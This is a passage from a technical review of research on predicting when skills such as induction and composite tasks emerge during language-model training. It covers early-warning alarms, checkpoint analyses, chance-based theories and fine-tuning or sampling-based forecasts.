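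The timing of these skills can also change without much effect on the average loss. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of text, some of them after initial training on artificial data. They tested the models on 17 of Liu and colleagues' simple and composite tasks. A model trained first on logical derivations ended with a mean accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for one trained first on strings of nested brackets. Both had the same perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on unseen text, 11.074. There was only one full run of each kind, so the size of the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

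### Components without the composite

Having some components does not guarantee that a model will learn the composite. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 on prompts that pair examples with labels. From the first checkpoint tested, the 1-billion-parameter model could copy a repeated label. It later learned to withhold an answer when every label appeared only once. The last part of the circuit, retrieving the label that belongs to the right class, had not appeared in this model after 4 trillion tokens, but it appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model by 630 billion. Treating the first two parts as a warning of the third would have caused a false alarm for the smaller model.

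Even a two-step composite can be very slow to appear. The simplest such question in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives three people's birth years, lists other people born in the same years, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model must follow the link to the right person and then retrieve the year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

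### Estimating a composite's learning curve

Liu and colleagues also used the models' activations to estimate how accuracy on a composite task changed during training. They gave a model prompts containing examples of a task and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer. They then averaged the activations over the prompts the model answered correctly to get a function vector, which summarizes how the model represents the task.

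To estimate the curve for a composite task c, the method first measures the similarity between the function vectors of every pair of tasks:

K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Kernel ridge regression then converts the similarities into a weight for each of the other tasks. If a_j(t) is the accuracy on task j at step t, the estimate is

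â_c(t) = Σ_j w_j·a_j(t), with w = (K + λI)⁻¹k_c.

Here K contains the similarities among the other tasks, k_c contains their similarities to c, and λ keeps the weights from becoming too large. The weights are the same at every step. If two tasks had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the model scored 90% and 20% on them at some checkpoint, the estimate for the composite would be 69%.

The researchers left out composites on which accuracy barely changed, mostly those that reverse a word, and tested the method on the remaining 26. Across models, the mean R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, and the mean absolute error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. R² here is the squared correlation between the estimated and actual curves, so it can be high when the curves have similar shapes but reach different levels.

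When the method uses only simple tasks, its average R² over the nine models falls only from 0.75 to 0.69, but its mean error more than doubles, from 11 to 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their components don't capture, which they call a composition bottleneck. One possible source is that errors compound across steps, so a model can be much less accurate on a composite task than on each of its components.

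Another possible reason is that the full set contains close relatives of the missing task. When the missing task is capitalized French-to-English translation, where R² was 0.99, the set still includes capitalized Spanish-to-English translation. Most curves rise during training and would correlate anyway, so a comparison with the plain average of the other tasks' curves would help show how much the function vectors contribute.

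The method doesn't forecast a skill. Estimating the composite's accuracy at 300 billion tokens requires the scores on the other tasks at 300 billion tokens, when one could test the composite directly. It also requires the composite's function vector, which comes only from correct answers, so the model must already answer correctly some of the time when the researchers extract it. Finding those answers means testing the composite at least once. Finally, Liu and colleagues smooth each curve over neighboring checkpoints, which mixes in scores from later in training.

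A real forecast would use only scores from before the prediction. It would also need a way to construct the composite's vector before the model can do the task, perhaps from the component skills' vectors. The stable order of tasks might still be useful for monitoring, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because it could show whether a new model is learning some skills unusually early or late.

### The same skill in ten training runs

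Liu and colleagues compared models that differed in size, data and design. In their Pythia experiments, Baherwani and colleagues compared runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed. They tested four skills with one prompt each: finishing a copy of a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered pattern, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people.

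They define the point of emergence as the first step at which the correct token is the model's most likely next token. This coincides with the abrupt jump in that token's probability described earlier. In the copying task, the point of emergence varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never reached it. All ten runs reached it at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models generally reached it earlier.

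Broad measures vary much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which introduced most of these runs, found that average benchmark accuracy was consistent across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose losses had spiked during training. But runs with similar accuracy didn't always get the same questions right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between different seeds' answers was only about 0.5 for most of training.

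Steady improvement from different starting weights would also produce this variation in finishing times, as in the parity experiments, so the variation doesn't mean that training searches at random for each skill. The Pythia seeds change both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so these runs can't show which causes the variation.

The emergence time also varied between prompts for the same skill in the same run, so Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts for their main analysis. They suggest that a model may learn an algorithm at one time and learn when to apply it at another.

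Experiments with a larger model also suggest that a benchmark can combine separate skills. Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 on a mixture of news and MMLU questions and found that the resulting models' scores formed two clusters. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, one cluster scored near 0% because those models had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Much of the gap therefore came from the answer format, a component skill that the models needed before they could show any knowledge.

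### Inserting attention from the next checkpoint

To find out what changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced a head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the later checkpoint's pattern. They left the rest of the earlier model unchanged, including the information the head copies from each position.

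They tested each head separately and kept the 16 whose replacement most increased the probability of the correct token. They excluded heads that only attended more to the first token in the prompt, which is common in language models and was unlikely to explain the skill. Inserting the patterns of all 16 heads together recovered most of the jump, and inserting fewer recovered less. In the copying task, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognizable patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the text to be copied.

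The Pythia experiment shows that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right attention patterns. But in the matrix-completion experiment, transplanting the final attention weights into an early checkpoint did not help. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the Pythia patterns came from the next checkpoint. Inserting them into progressively earlier checkpoints would show when the rest of the model became able to use them.

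The experiment does not show that the attention patterns were partly formed before the jump. A finished pattern could make the skill emerge earlier whether the pattern had developed gradually or had only just appeared. Zucchet and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, because they trained new networks with attention patterns taken from partway through the plateau.

The result also partly reflects selection, because the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement. A separate check suggests that the heads were useful for more than one prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts shared 23% of their combined members on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. However, the overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across runs.

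### Watching attention when the answer is known

Researchers don't know in advance where a model should attend in ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues avoid this problem with an artificial parity task. They call it the linear-map task because its outputs are Ax mod 2, where x contains the input bits and each row of the matrix A selects the bits that matter for one output.

Each sudden drop in the total loss therefore corresponds to learning one row of A. During a drop between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to concentrate it on the inputs for that row. The entropy of their attention, which is lower when attention is more concentrated, fell at the same time as the loss. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

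These curves show no early warning, but entropy is poor at detecting a pattern that is just starting to form. Entropy is 2.77 nats when attention is spread evenly over 16 inputs. If the share going to each of the three correct inputs doubles from 1/16 to 1/8, entropy falls only to 2.68, or about 3%. The published measure also sums entropy over all 16 outputs, so early progress on one row would be even harder to see. Gopalani and Hu's attention measure, the share of attention on the correct inputs, would be more sensitive and is easy to calculate here because the researchers know A.

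Without the attention bonus that removed the plateau, learning depended on how many inputs each output needed. With 16 inputs, learning was hardest when each output depended on about half of them. With 32, the networks almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them.

More attention heads helped even when the network's total width stayed the same. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so more heads are more likely to find one. This is reasonable, but the same result would also be expected if each head improved gradually from a different starting point. Tracking attention on the correct inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

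### What happens between checkpoints

A jump between two neighboring checkpoints may have taken a few steps or the whole interval. After the first 1,000 steps, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. In Howe's small transformers, the previous-token head forms before the composite skill, and a lead of that length could fall entirely between two Pythia checkpoints.

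Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are even further apart. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. With checkpoints this far apart, researchers can find the order in which many skills appear, but they can learn little about how a composite skill develops after its components appear.

The gaps between checkpoints are especially troublesome at the beginning of training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters and found that the circuits formed within roughly the first 2% of training. One of the models, OLMoE, already had its induction circuit at its earliest public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so the public checkpoints don't show how the circuit formed. In OLMo 1B, the circuit appeared between the checkpoints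 Xu examined at 10 and 23 billion tokens.

Following the finished circuit backward can also miss heads that belonged to it only early in training. Of all the heads in the early or final induction circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads later took on other roles, while new heads joined the circuit. Xu also reports that each final induction head he sampled showed a more varied output at or before the checkpoint at which it qualified as an induction head. The change could have first appeared at that same checkpoint, so this result alone does not establish that it comes early enough to be a useful warning.

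Some internal changes are visible before the corresponding skill appears, even with widely spaced checkpoints. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studies how models answer questions about a list of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear". In trained models, a question about Bob moves the internal state toward a direction that represents the second fact, whatever names the list contains. Early in training, OLMo-2 7B organized its states by the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens, it had switched to organizing them by the order of the facts, but it could not yet answer reliably.

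The internal change is better evidence of hidden progress in ordinary pretraining than the order of the test scores, because it came before OLMo-2 could reliably answer the same kind of question. Zhou showed that adding the direction for another fact can change trained models' answers, so these models use this information. It is less certain whether the early change helped OLMo-2 learn the skill, since the experiment did not alter its training.

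More frequent checkpoints would show whether the changes between existing ones are gradual. Researchers could restart from the checkpoint before a jump and save the weights every few steps, without repeating the whole training run, because Van der Wal and colleagues released the training data in the order used for each Pythia seed. Measuring both attention and the correct token's log probability would show whether either began to change before the model gave the right answer.

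## Forecasts of when a skill will appear in small models

More frequent checkpoints can show whether a component changes before a skill appears, but a forecast also has to say in advance when the skill will appear, with a margin of error, and shouldn't give false alarms in runs where it never does. Howe tested the previous-token head against these standards as a warning of induction, using small transformers and frequent measurements. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, also uses this head to estimate when induction appears, but argues that the last step in forming a skill happens by chance.

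### What turns a signal into a forecast

In Howe's protocol, the event to forecast is the first time the network's performance passes a fixed level. The forecaster uses only the measurements up to the current step and can raise one alarm. An alarm after the event has a lead time of zero, and a run counts as a miss if the network learns the skill but the forecaster never raises an alarm.

Whether an alarm counts as early or late can depend on how the event is defined. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a run on a nested-bracket task in which accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above it until step 11,900. An alarm at step 5,000 would be 4,100 steps late if the event is the first crossing, but 6,900 steps early if it is the point after which accuracy stays above 98%. In Howe's language experiments, the network must pass the threshold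 at two evaluations in a row.

A signal can perfectly separate successful runs from failed ones but come too late to predict success. The alarm in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) went off in all 15 grokking runs and none of the 15 control runs, but the median alarm came 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an average error of 4.1% in predicting when grokking will happen, but those predictions were made just one step beforehand. For real forecasts, the paper recommends a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps.

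Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the skill never appears, which excludes runs that ended too early. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) found that eight failed runs on a memory task for recurrent networks succeeded when only the learning-rate schedule changed. An alarm in one of those failed runs could therefore have been right.

Howe therefore built blocked runs, in which the skill cannot form. For induction, ten used training data without repeated passages, and five used single-layer networks. Howe chose alarm thresholds with a false-alarm limit of 5%, which allows no false alarms when there are fewer than 20 blocked runs. Even so, zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

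Finally, researchers have to choose the rule before they train the runs that test it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) shows how unstable an alarm can be. On one set of random seeds, the alarm went off 574 steps early, with an uncertainty range from 226 steps late to 2,426 steps early. On another set, the same alarm never went off, even in the five runs that grokked.

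### The previous-token head as an alarm

Howe trained 30 transformers, which differed only in their seeds, on an artificial language. Each token's probability depended on the token before it, and some passages repeated at varying distances, so the networks could not succeed by copying from a fixed distance. The event to be forecast was an advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated text. The alarm went off when the best previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, where 1 means the head attends only to the previous token.

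The networks learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Every alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the network learned the skill, and the order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the networks learned it (rank correlation 0.977, 95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time it took to learn the skill.

The loss threshold ranked the runs equally well, but Howe chose it with the results already known. Even with that advantage, its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps after the skill appeared. The timing of a slight early improvement in copying did not predict when a network would learn the full skill (rank correlation −0.03).

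Howe used split-conformal calibration to turn the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. This method measures the forecast's errors on one group of runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover the desired share of them. Calibrating on 15 of the 30 runs gave an interval 300 steps wide, which contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. Without the alarm, an interval based only on the range of earlier results would have had to be 1,750 steps wide.

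Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new settings. The table also includes a later test of a different rule, whose window width depends on when the alarm occurs.

| Change from the original runs | Window for the event | Events inside the window | Median lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New seeds only | 300 steps | 15 of 15 | 975 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 300 steps | 10 of 10 | 1,012 |
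| New table of token probabilities | 300 steps | 9 of 10 | 988 |
| New learning rate | Proportional to alarm time | 5 of 5 | Not reported |

Neither test of the 300-step window had a false alarm, though each included only three blocked runs. The same program generated the new table, so the language's structure stayed the same, although Howe describes the table as an entirely different language.

### When the head forms for another reason

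Howe had expected the head to form even in the ten original runs without repeated passages, but its score there never rose above 0.061. The networks could predict each token from the current one alone, so attending to the previous token had no benefit.

In the language where the previous token is useful even when nothing repeats, the simple rule raised false alarms in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

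Howe's revised alarm solved the problem by combining two weak signals. It goes off only when the head's score and the early improvement in copying both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. It had no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that learned induction, the alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal alone went off too early in two of those ten runs.

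Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm never went off in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. But the revised alarm relies less on hidden progress than the simple one, because it waits for a small change in what the network can do. Building it also required knowing the component, the skill and a plausible way for the component to form without the skill. For an unfamiliar skill, nobody would know which such case to test.

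### A window that grows with the alarm time

A fixed delay of 975 steps worked in the early tests because the changes to the settings hardly affected the speed of learning. But Howe found that the gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate was halved, and 2.35 times as long when the batch size was halved. With a gap of about 2,200 steps, a window that closes 1,125 steps after the alarm would end about 1,100 steps before the event.

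The ratio of the two times was more stable. In 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm came between 74% and 90% of the way to the event, with a median of 84%. Howe turned this range into the final rule:

1.11 × t_alarm ≤ t_event ≤ 1.36 × t_alarm.

The best single estimate of the event's timing is 1.19 times the alarm time. If the alarm goes off at step 6,000, the rule predicts the event between steps 6,660 and 8,160, most likely around step 7,140. The earlier rule would have predicted steps 6,825 to 7,125, a window one-fifth as wide.

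Such a wide window adds little for a run with the original settings, because the 30 original events spanned only 1,750 steps. Anyone who had seen those runs could have forecast the event almost as precisely without looking inside the network. The rule is more useful when the settings change, since event times across the 80 runs varied by a factor of three.

The window's limits are also close to the most extreme ratios in those 80 runs, so they don't correspond to a chosen level such as 90%. In the test with a new learning rate, the five ratios fell between 1.16 and 1.23, well inside the window, but five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Howe doesn't know why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way to the event, or whether the fraction would be similar for other skills.

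### Public models and forecasts from training settings

Public checkpoints can show whether the previous-token head forms before the skill, but not whether its formation predicts when the skill will appear in a given run. Howe measured five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the advantage on repeated text was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage was 9.7 nats.

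*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) independently found a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in two of these models. The score also rose before the skill appeared in two generations of OLMo. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 but no advantage on repeated text. Its skill first passed the threshold at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. These checkpoints are too far apart to give a precise ratio between alarm and event.

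Arrival also doesn't guarantee that a skill will last. The smallest Pythia model's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

All five Pythia models learned induction between the same two checkpoints, as one would expect if the training settings largely determine the time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for this dependence. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

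U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by about 23% but increases tokens by 55%. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. In partly artificial text, they formed only when tokens recurred often enough and each was reliably followed by the same token.

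This forecast is available before training starts, which is earlier than any alarm could sound. But it gives the same time for every run with the same settings, so it cannot explain why some of Howe's 30 networks took up to 1.31 times as long as others. The formula could give a rough time in advance, and the alarm could refine it during the run.

### Alarms that failed in grokking

Howe developed the testing protocol on 466 grokking runs in modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Some of these runs used altered training methods that shifted the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100. One method held the overall size of the weights fixed. Another encouraged the network to form similar representations of inputs that the task treats as equivalent. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) examines this second method further.

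Under ordinary training, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning for digit recognition, or 60% of the delay before grokking. It had no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe tuned it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with altered training methods, the warning largely disappeared. It had avoided false alarms by relying on measurements such as weight size, which the new methods changed.

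A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. Howe's best repair combined this probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown grokking was possible. This alarm gave a median warning of 12,400 steps under the altered training and missed no events. It worked because Howe already knew something about what causes grokking in these networks, and researchers would not have such knowledge for most skills.

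Other failures could not be fixed this way. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digits, nor did thresholds fitted to digits work for arithmetic. In arithmetic, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit on false alarms, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed before grokking. A spectral measure that needed no knowledge of the task initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it had mostly been detecting the altered training method, and it raised false alarms on fresh blocked runs.

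That last failure is a reason to be cautious about other general-purpose warnings. *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Howe, Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derived spectral warning signals for four kinds of transition but did not report lead times, false-alarm rates or calibrated intervals.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a much earlier sign of grokking in the training loss. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. The pattern of oscillation across these settings resembled the pattern of accuracy on unseen pairs after 10,000 steps.

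This could save researchers from running long experiments that are unlikely to succeed, but it predicts only whether a network will grok, not when. The evidence is mainly a comparison of two maps, with no fixed threshold for raising an alarm. Notsawo and colleagues caution that high learning rates can strengthen the oscillations without causing grokking.

### The last step as a chance event

Dong proposes a general explanation of why skills appear suddenly. On this account, the missing parts of a circuit have to line up in a single attempt, and getting all but one of them right doesn't bring the network any closer. The rate at which a skill forms is

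J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads not yet used for another task. The attempt rate is ν, and σ(c) is the push from the training data, which depends on c, the share of the data that rewards the skill. K is the number of parts that must line up, β is the difficulty of each part, and D is the rate at which partly formed circuits fall apart.

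The exponential term comes from multiplying probabilities. If each part has a 10% chance of being in place during an attempt, three independent parts have a 0.1% chance of being in place together, so the network needs 1,000 attempts on average. If each part stayed in place once learned, as in Okawa and colleagues' toy model of composite skills, the average would be about 18. Dong's account therefore depends on the network losing partial progress.

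If the chance of learning the skill at each step also stays constant, a network that has trained for 10,000 steps without learning it is no closer to doing so than one that has trained for 100. This is the only case in which Barak and colleagues' definition allows no progress measure.

#### Evidence from small networks

Dong tested the idea by training small transformers on artificial tasks many times. In easy settings, the spread of waiting times across 60 seeds was only about 7% of the mean. In the hardest settings, the distribution of waiting times was close to that of a memoryless process. Learning time in those settings was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of attention heads, as expected if each head offers another chance. Barak and colleagues did not see a proportional speedup from adding neurons in parity learning. Dong later discovered that the networks in the hardest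 settings had learned a shortcut with only two parts, so these results don't show how the wait depends on the number of parts.

A parity task without shortcuts provided better evidence on that point. Dong taught the networks some of the relevant bits in advance and measured how long they took to learn the rest. With three bits left to learn, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-bit parity, 6,225 for a four-bit parity and 5,412 for a five-bit parity. The wait therefore seems to depend on the number of missing parts rather than the total number. But all three confidence intervals include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

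Dong reports that a language model's score on a skill is almost flat before the skill appears, rising by between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per step. At the higher rate, the score would rise by only 0.005 in 500 steps. But accuracy was also flat in Barak and colleagues' parity networks, so a flat score doesn't show that a network can learn the skill only by chance.

Dong also removed single heads from Pythia models shortly after they had learned various skills. Removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the skill, while removing a random head left all of it. The method partly guarantees this result, because Dong identified the necessary heads by checking whether removing each one destroyed the skill. The result also concerns only finished circuits, and a circuit that needs every part to work can still have formed gradually.

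#### The unproved assumption

The memoryless wait follows mathematically only if training "mixes" well before the skill appears. Dong means that the network moves around its possible states quickly enough that its starting point stops mattering, so each new attempt has the same chance of success. Dong says that nobody has proved this for transformers. The assumption implies memoryless waits, so observing them in some small networks is consistent with it but doesn't establish it.

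Dong proves that partial answers receive no credit in the parity task, but this doesn't rule out gradual learning from the weak gradient signal that Barak and colleagues found. Dong accepts this and suggests that chance dominates only when batches are too small to reveal that signal.

### Dating induction from its precursor

Chance events can still have predictable averages, and Dong uses this to build a forecast. If a skill has K parts and one of them forms first, the theory gives

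average time of the skill / average time of the first part = e^(β(K−1)).

For induction, K is 2. Dong fitted a ratio of 1.241 to five Pythia models, so if a previous-token head appears at step 600, induction should appear at about step 745. Dong then applied this ratio, without refitting it, to six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25% of the observed time, with a median error of 5%. In OLMo-1B, the measured ratio was 1.244.

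As a placebo test, Dong tried to estimate when induction appears using 200 randomly chosen heads. The error was 42.5%, which Dong considers no better than guessing. The previous-token head gave an error of 8.7% in the same comparison, so the signal is specific to that head.

However, the precision of the Pythia forecasts is less impressive than it looks. Dong dates each component by interpolating between checkpoints to estimate when its score passes 0.5. In the models that Howe and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* measured, the previous-token and induction scores both pass 0.5 between consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. Interpolating their published scores on a logarithmic scale puts the two crossings at about steps 595 and 729, a ratio of 1.22. This calculation does not appear in any of the papers, but it shows that a ratio close to Dong's can come from interpolating two scores between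 the same pair of checkpoints.

Dong repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with linear interpolation, and the median errors ranged from 4.4% to 13.0%, so the result doesn't depend on one choice. But if nearly all the models learn induction at the same point in training, predicting that point for every model would also give small errors. A comparison with that constant forecast would be a harder test than the comparison with random heads.

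### What each account can predict

The two forecasting rules are almost the same in practice. Both multiply the time at which the previous-token head forms by a constant, 1.19 for Howe and 1.24 for Dong, although they use different thresholds for when the head has formed. They differ in what they predict for individual runs after that point.

If the remaining wait were memoryless, it would vary widely. With an average of 975 steps, only about 11% of runs would wait between 825 and 1,125 steps, but all 30 runs in Howe's original experiment did. A fixed delay followed by a random wait could fit those results, but the random part would have to average only about 75 steps. The 11% and 75-step figures follow from the properties of a memoryless process and are not in either paper.

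Chance therefore played little part in the final stage of Howe's runs, which look more like Dong's easy settings. The waits in those settings are not memoryless, so Dong's derivation of the ratio does not apply, though the ratio may still be useful. Harder skills could behave differently. Baherwani and colleagues found much wider variation between Pythia seeds on a copying prompt, but did not test whether an earlier component predicted each run's timing.

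Howe's results are also a problem for the idea that partial progress has no effect. Dong expects parts to form early when they are useful by themselves. In Howe's original language, the previous-token head was useless without repeated passages and did not form. With repeated passages, it formed well before induction. Something in the training signal, possibly a weaker form of copying, must have favored the head before the network had the complete skill.

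Dong's theory is more useful for predicting whether a skill can appear at all. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that had not yet learned induction, mixing repeated passages into ordinary text. Induction did not appear in any of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the data, but it appeared in four of five runs at 28%. Howe's alarm has no term for the data and could not have predicted this threshold.

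Adding the repeated passages too late slowed or prevented learning. When they were added after 600 steps on plain text, the model took about 1,100 steps to learn induction, instead of about 500. When they were added after 3,600 steps, the model did not learn induction in a further 4,400, apparently because too few uncommitted heads remained. The loss on unseen text kept falling during the wait, and the previous-token head kept growing. An alarm based on that head alone could therefore go off in a network that could no longer learn the skill from that mixture. Dong tested the dating rule only on models that did learn induction, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

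Neither approach forecasts the previous-token head itself. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that such a forecast may be impossible in transformers with ordinary softmax attention. In their simplified one-layer model, attention stays uniform until the amount of training data reaches a critical value, about 300 sequences in one experiment, and then jumps to the previous token with no earlier signal. With linear attention, the same pattern develops gradually.

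This conclusion and the successful forecasts of when induction appears concern different events, although Dong calls the forecasts a direct counterexample. Dong and Howe begin their forecasts once the head is forming, while Lavie and colleagues ask whether any sign precedes the head. Lavie and colleagues' theory also compares networks trained on different amounts of data rather than successive steps of one run, and Howe's measurements show the head's score passing through intermediate values in Pythia. Even so, if the first component of a skill can appear without warning, the longest possible warning of the skill is the time between that component's appearance and the skill's. In Howe's experiments, that interval was about a sixth of the time needed to learn the skill.

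## Prediction of sudden gains in large models

The forecasts for small models start from a component that researchers already know, such as the previous-token head. For most skills of large models, nobody knows the components. Researchers can instead look for traces of a skill in models that still fail the ordinary test, either by training the models briefly on the task or by giving them thousands of attempts at it.

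### Fine-tuning as a test of latent skill

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) try to predict how far the pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary text) must fall before a model beats chance on a task, when every available model does no better than guessing. Their solution uses fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one task.

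In one study, researchers took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies and gave others only a few worked examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned copies began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, so the skill appeared in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared at an even higher loss. Models of different sizes behaved alike if they had the same pretraining loss.

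The forecast describes accuracy as flat up to a point and rising in a straight line after it:

accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the pretraining loss, B is the accuracy from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the skill appears. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C.

Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt to predict the loss at which a model will show the skill without fine-tuning.

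Suppose, with invented constants, that k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7. The skill then appears at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 examples, 2.01 with 500, and 1.78 with five examples in a prompt. A lab whose best model has reached a loss of 1.9 could observe the first two points but would have to extrapolate to the third.

The researchers tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the observed point.

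They then removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit to see how early a prediction could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much computation as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K ratio is generous because it is based on the earliest success, even though a later attempt with more checkpoints narrowly failed.

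On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the three LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model of the same kind to check this. By this conversion, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to roughly a factor of three in model size, so a prediction that counts as successful can still be of limited use for planning.

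It is also unclear why fine-tuning works. It might quickly build a missing component or help the model use components it already has. Only the second would be evidence of hidden progress. Zhao and colleagues, who found that models trained with many different random seeds split into two groups, suggest that small models may have the capacity for a skill but that ordinary text contains too few examples of it. In that case a lab could move the point of emergence by changing its training data, and a forecast fitted to the old data would be wrong.

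Snell and colleagues warn that the law may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method. Fine-tuning on one task may also reveal little about skills that combine many others, such as those an AI agent needs.

### Sampling until an answer passes

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure such low success rates with a procedure called PassUntil. It randomly samples the model's answers to a question until r of them pass an automatic check. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. In practice r is 1 or 2, and the procedure stops after about 100,000 attempts even if too few answers have passed.

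A model that passes each question once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions with one attempt each. PassUntil needs 10,000 attempts per question on average to find one correct answer from this model. This takes a lot of compute but produces a pass rate that researchers can compare between models.

For extrapolation, Hu and colleagues derive a law from the smooth decline of the loss with model size. If N is the number of parameters, the pass rate is approximately

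exp(−c·N^(−α)),

so the logarithm of the pass rate shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the model doubles in size. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters passes once in 10,000 attempts and one with 200 million passes once in 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, and the law gives the remaining rows of this invented example:

| Parameters | Pass rate | Expected score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
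| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 200 million | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 400 million | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 800 million | 2.1% | 2 |
| 1.6 billion | 5.4% | 5 |
| 3.2 billion | 11.2% | 11 |

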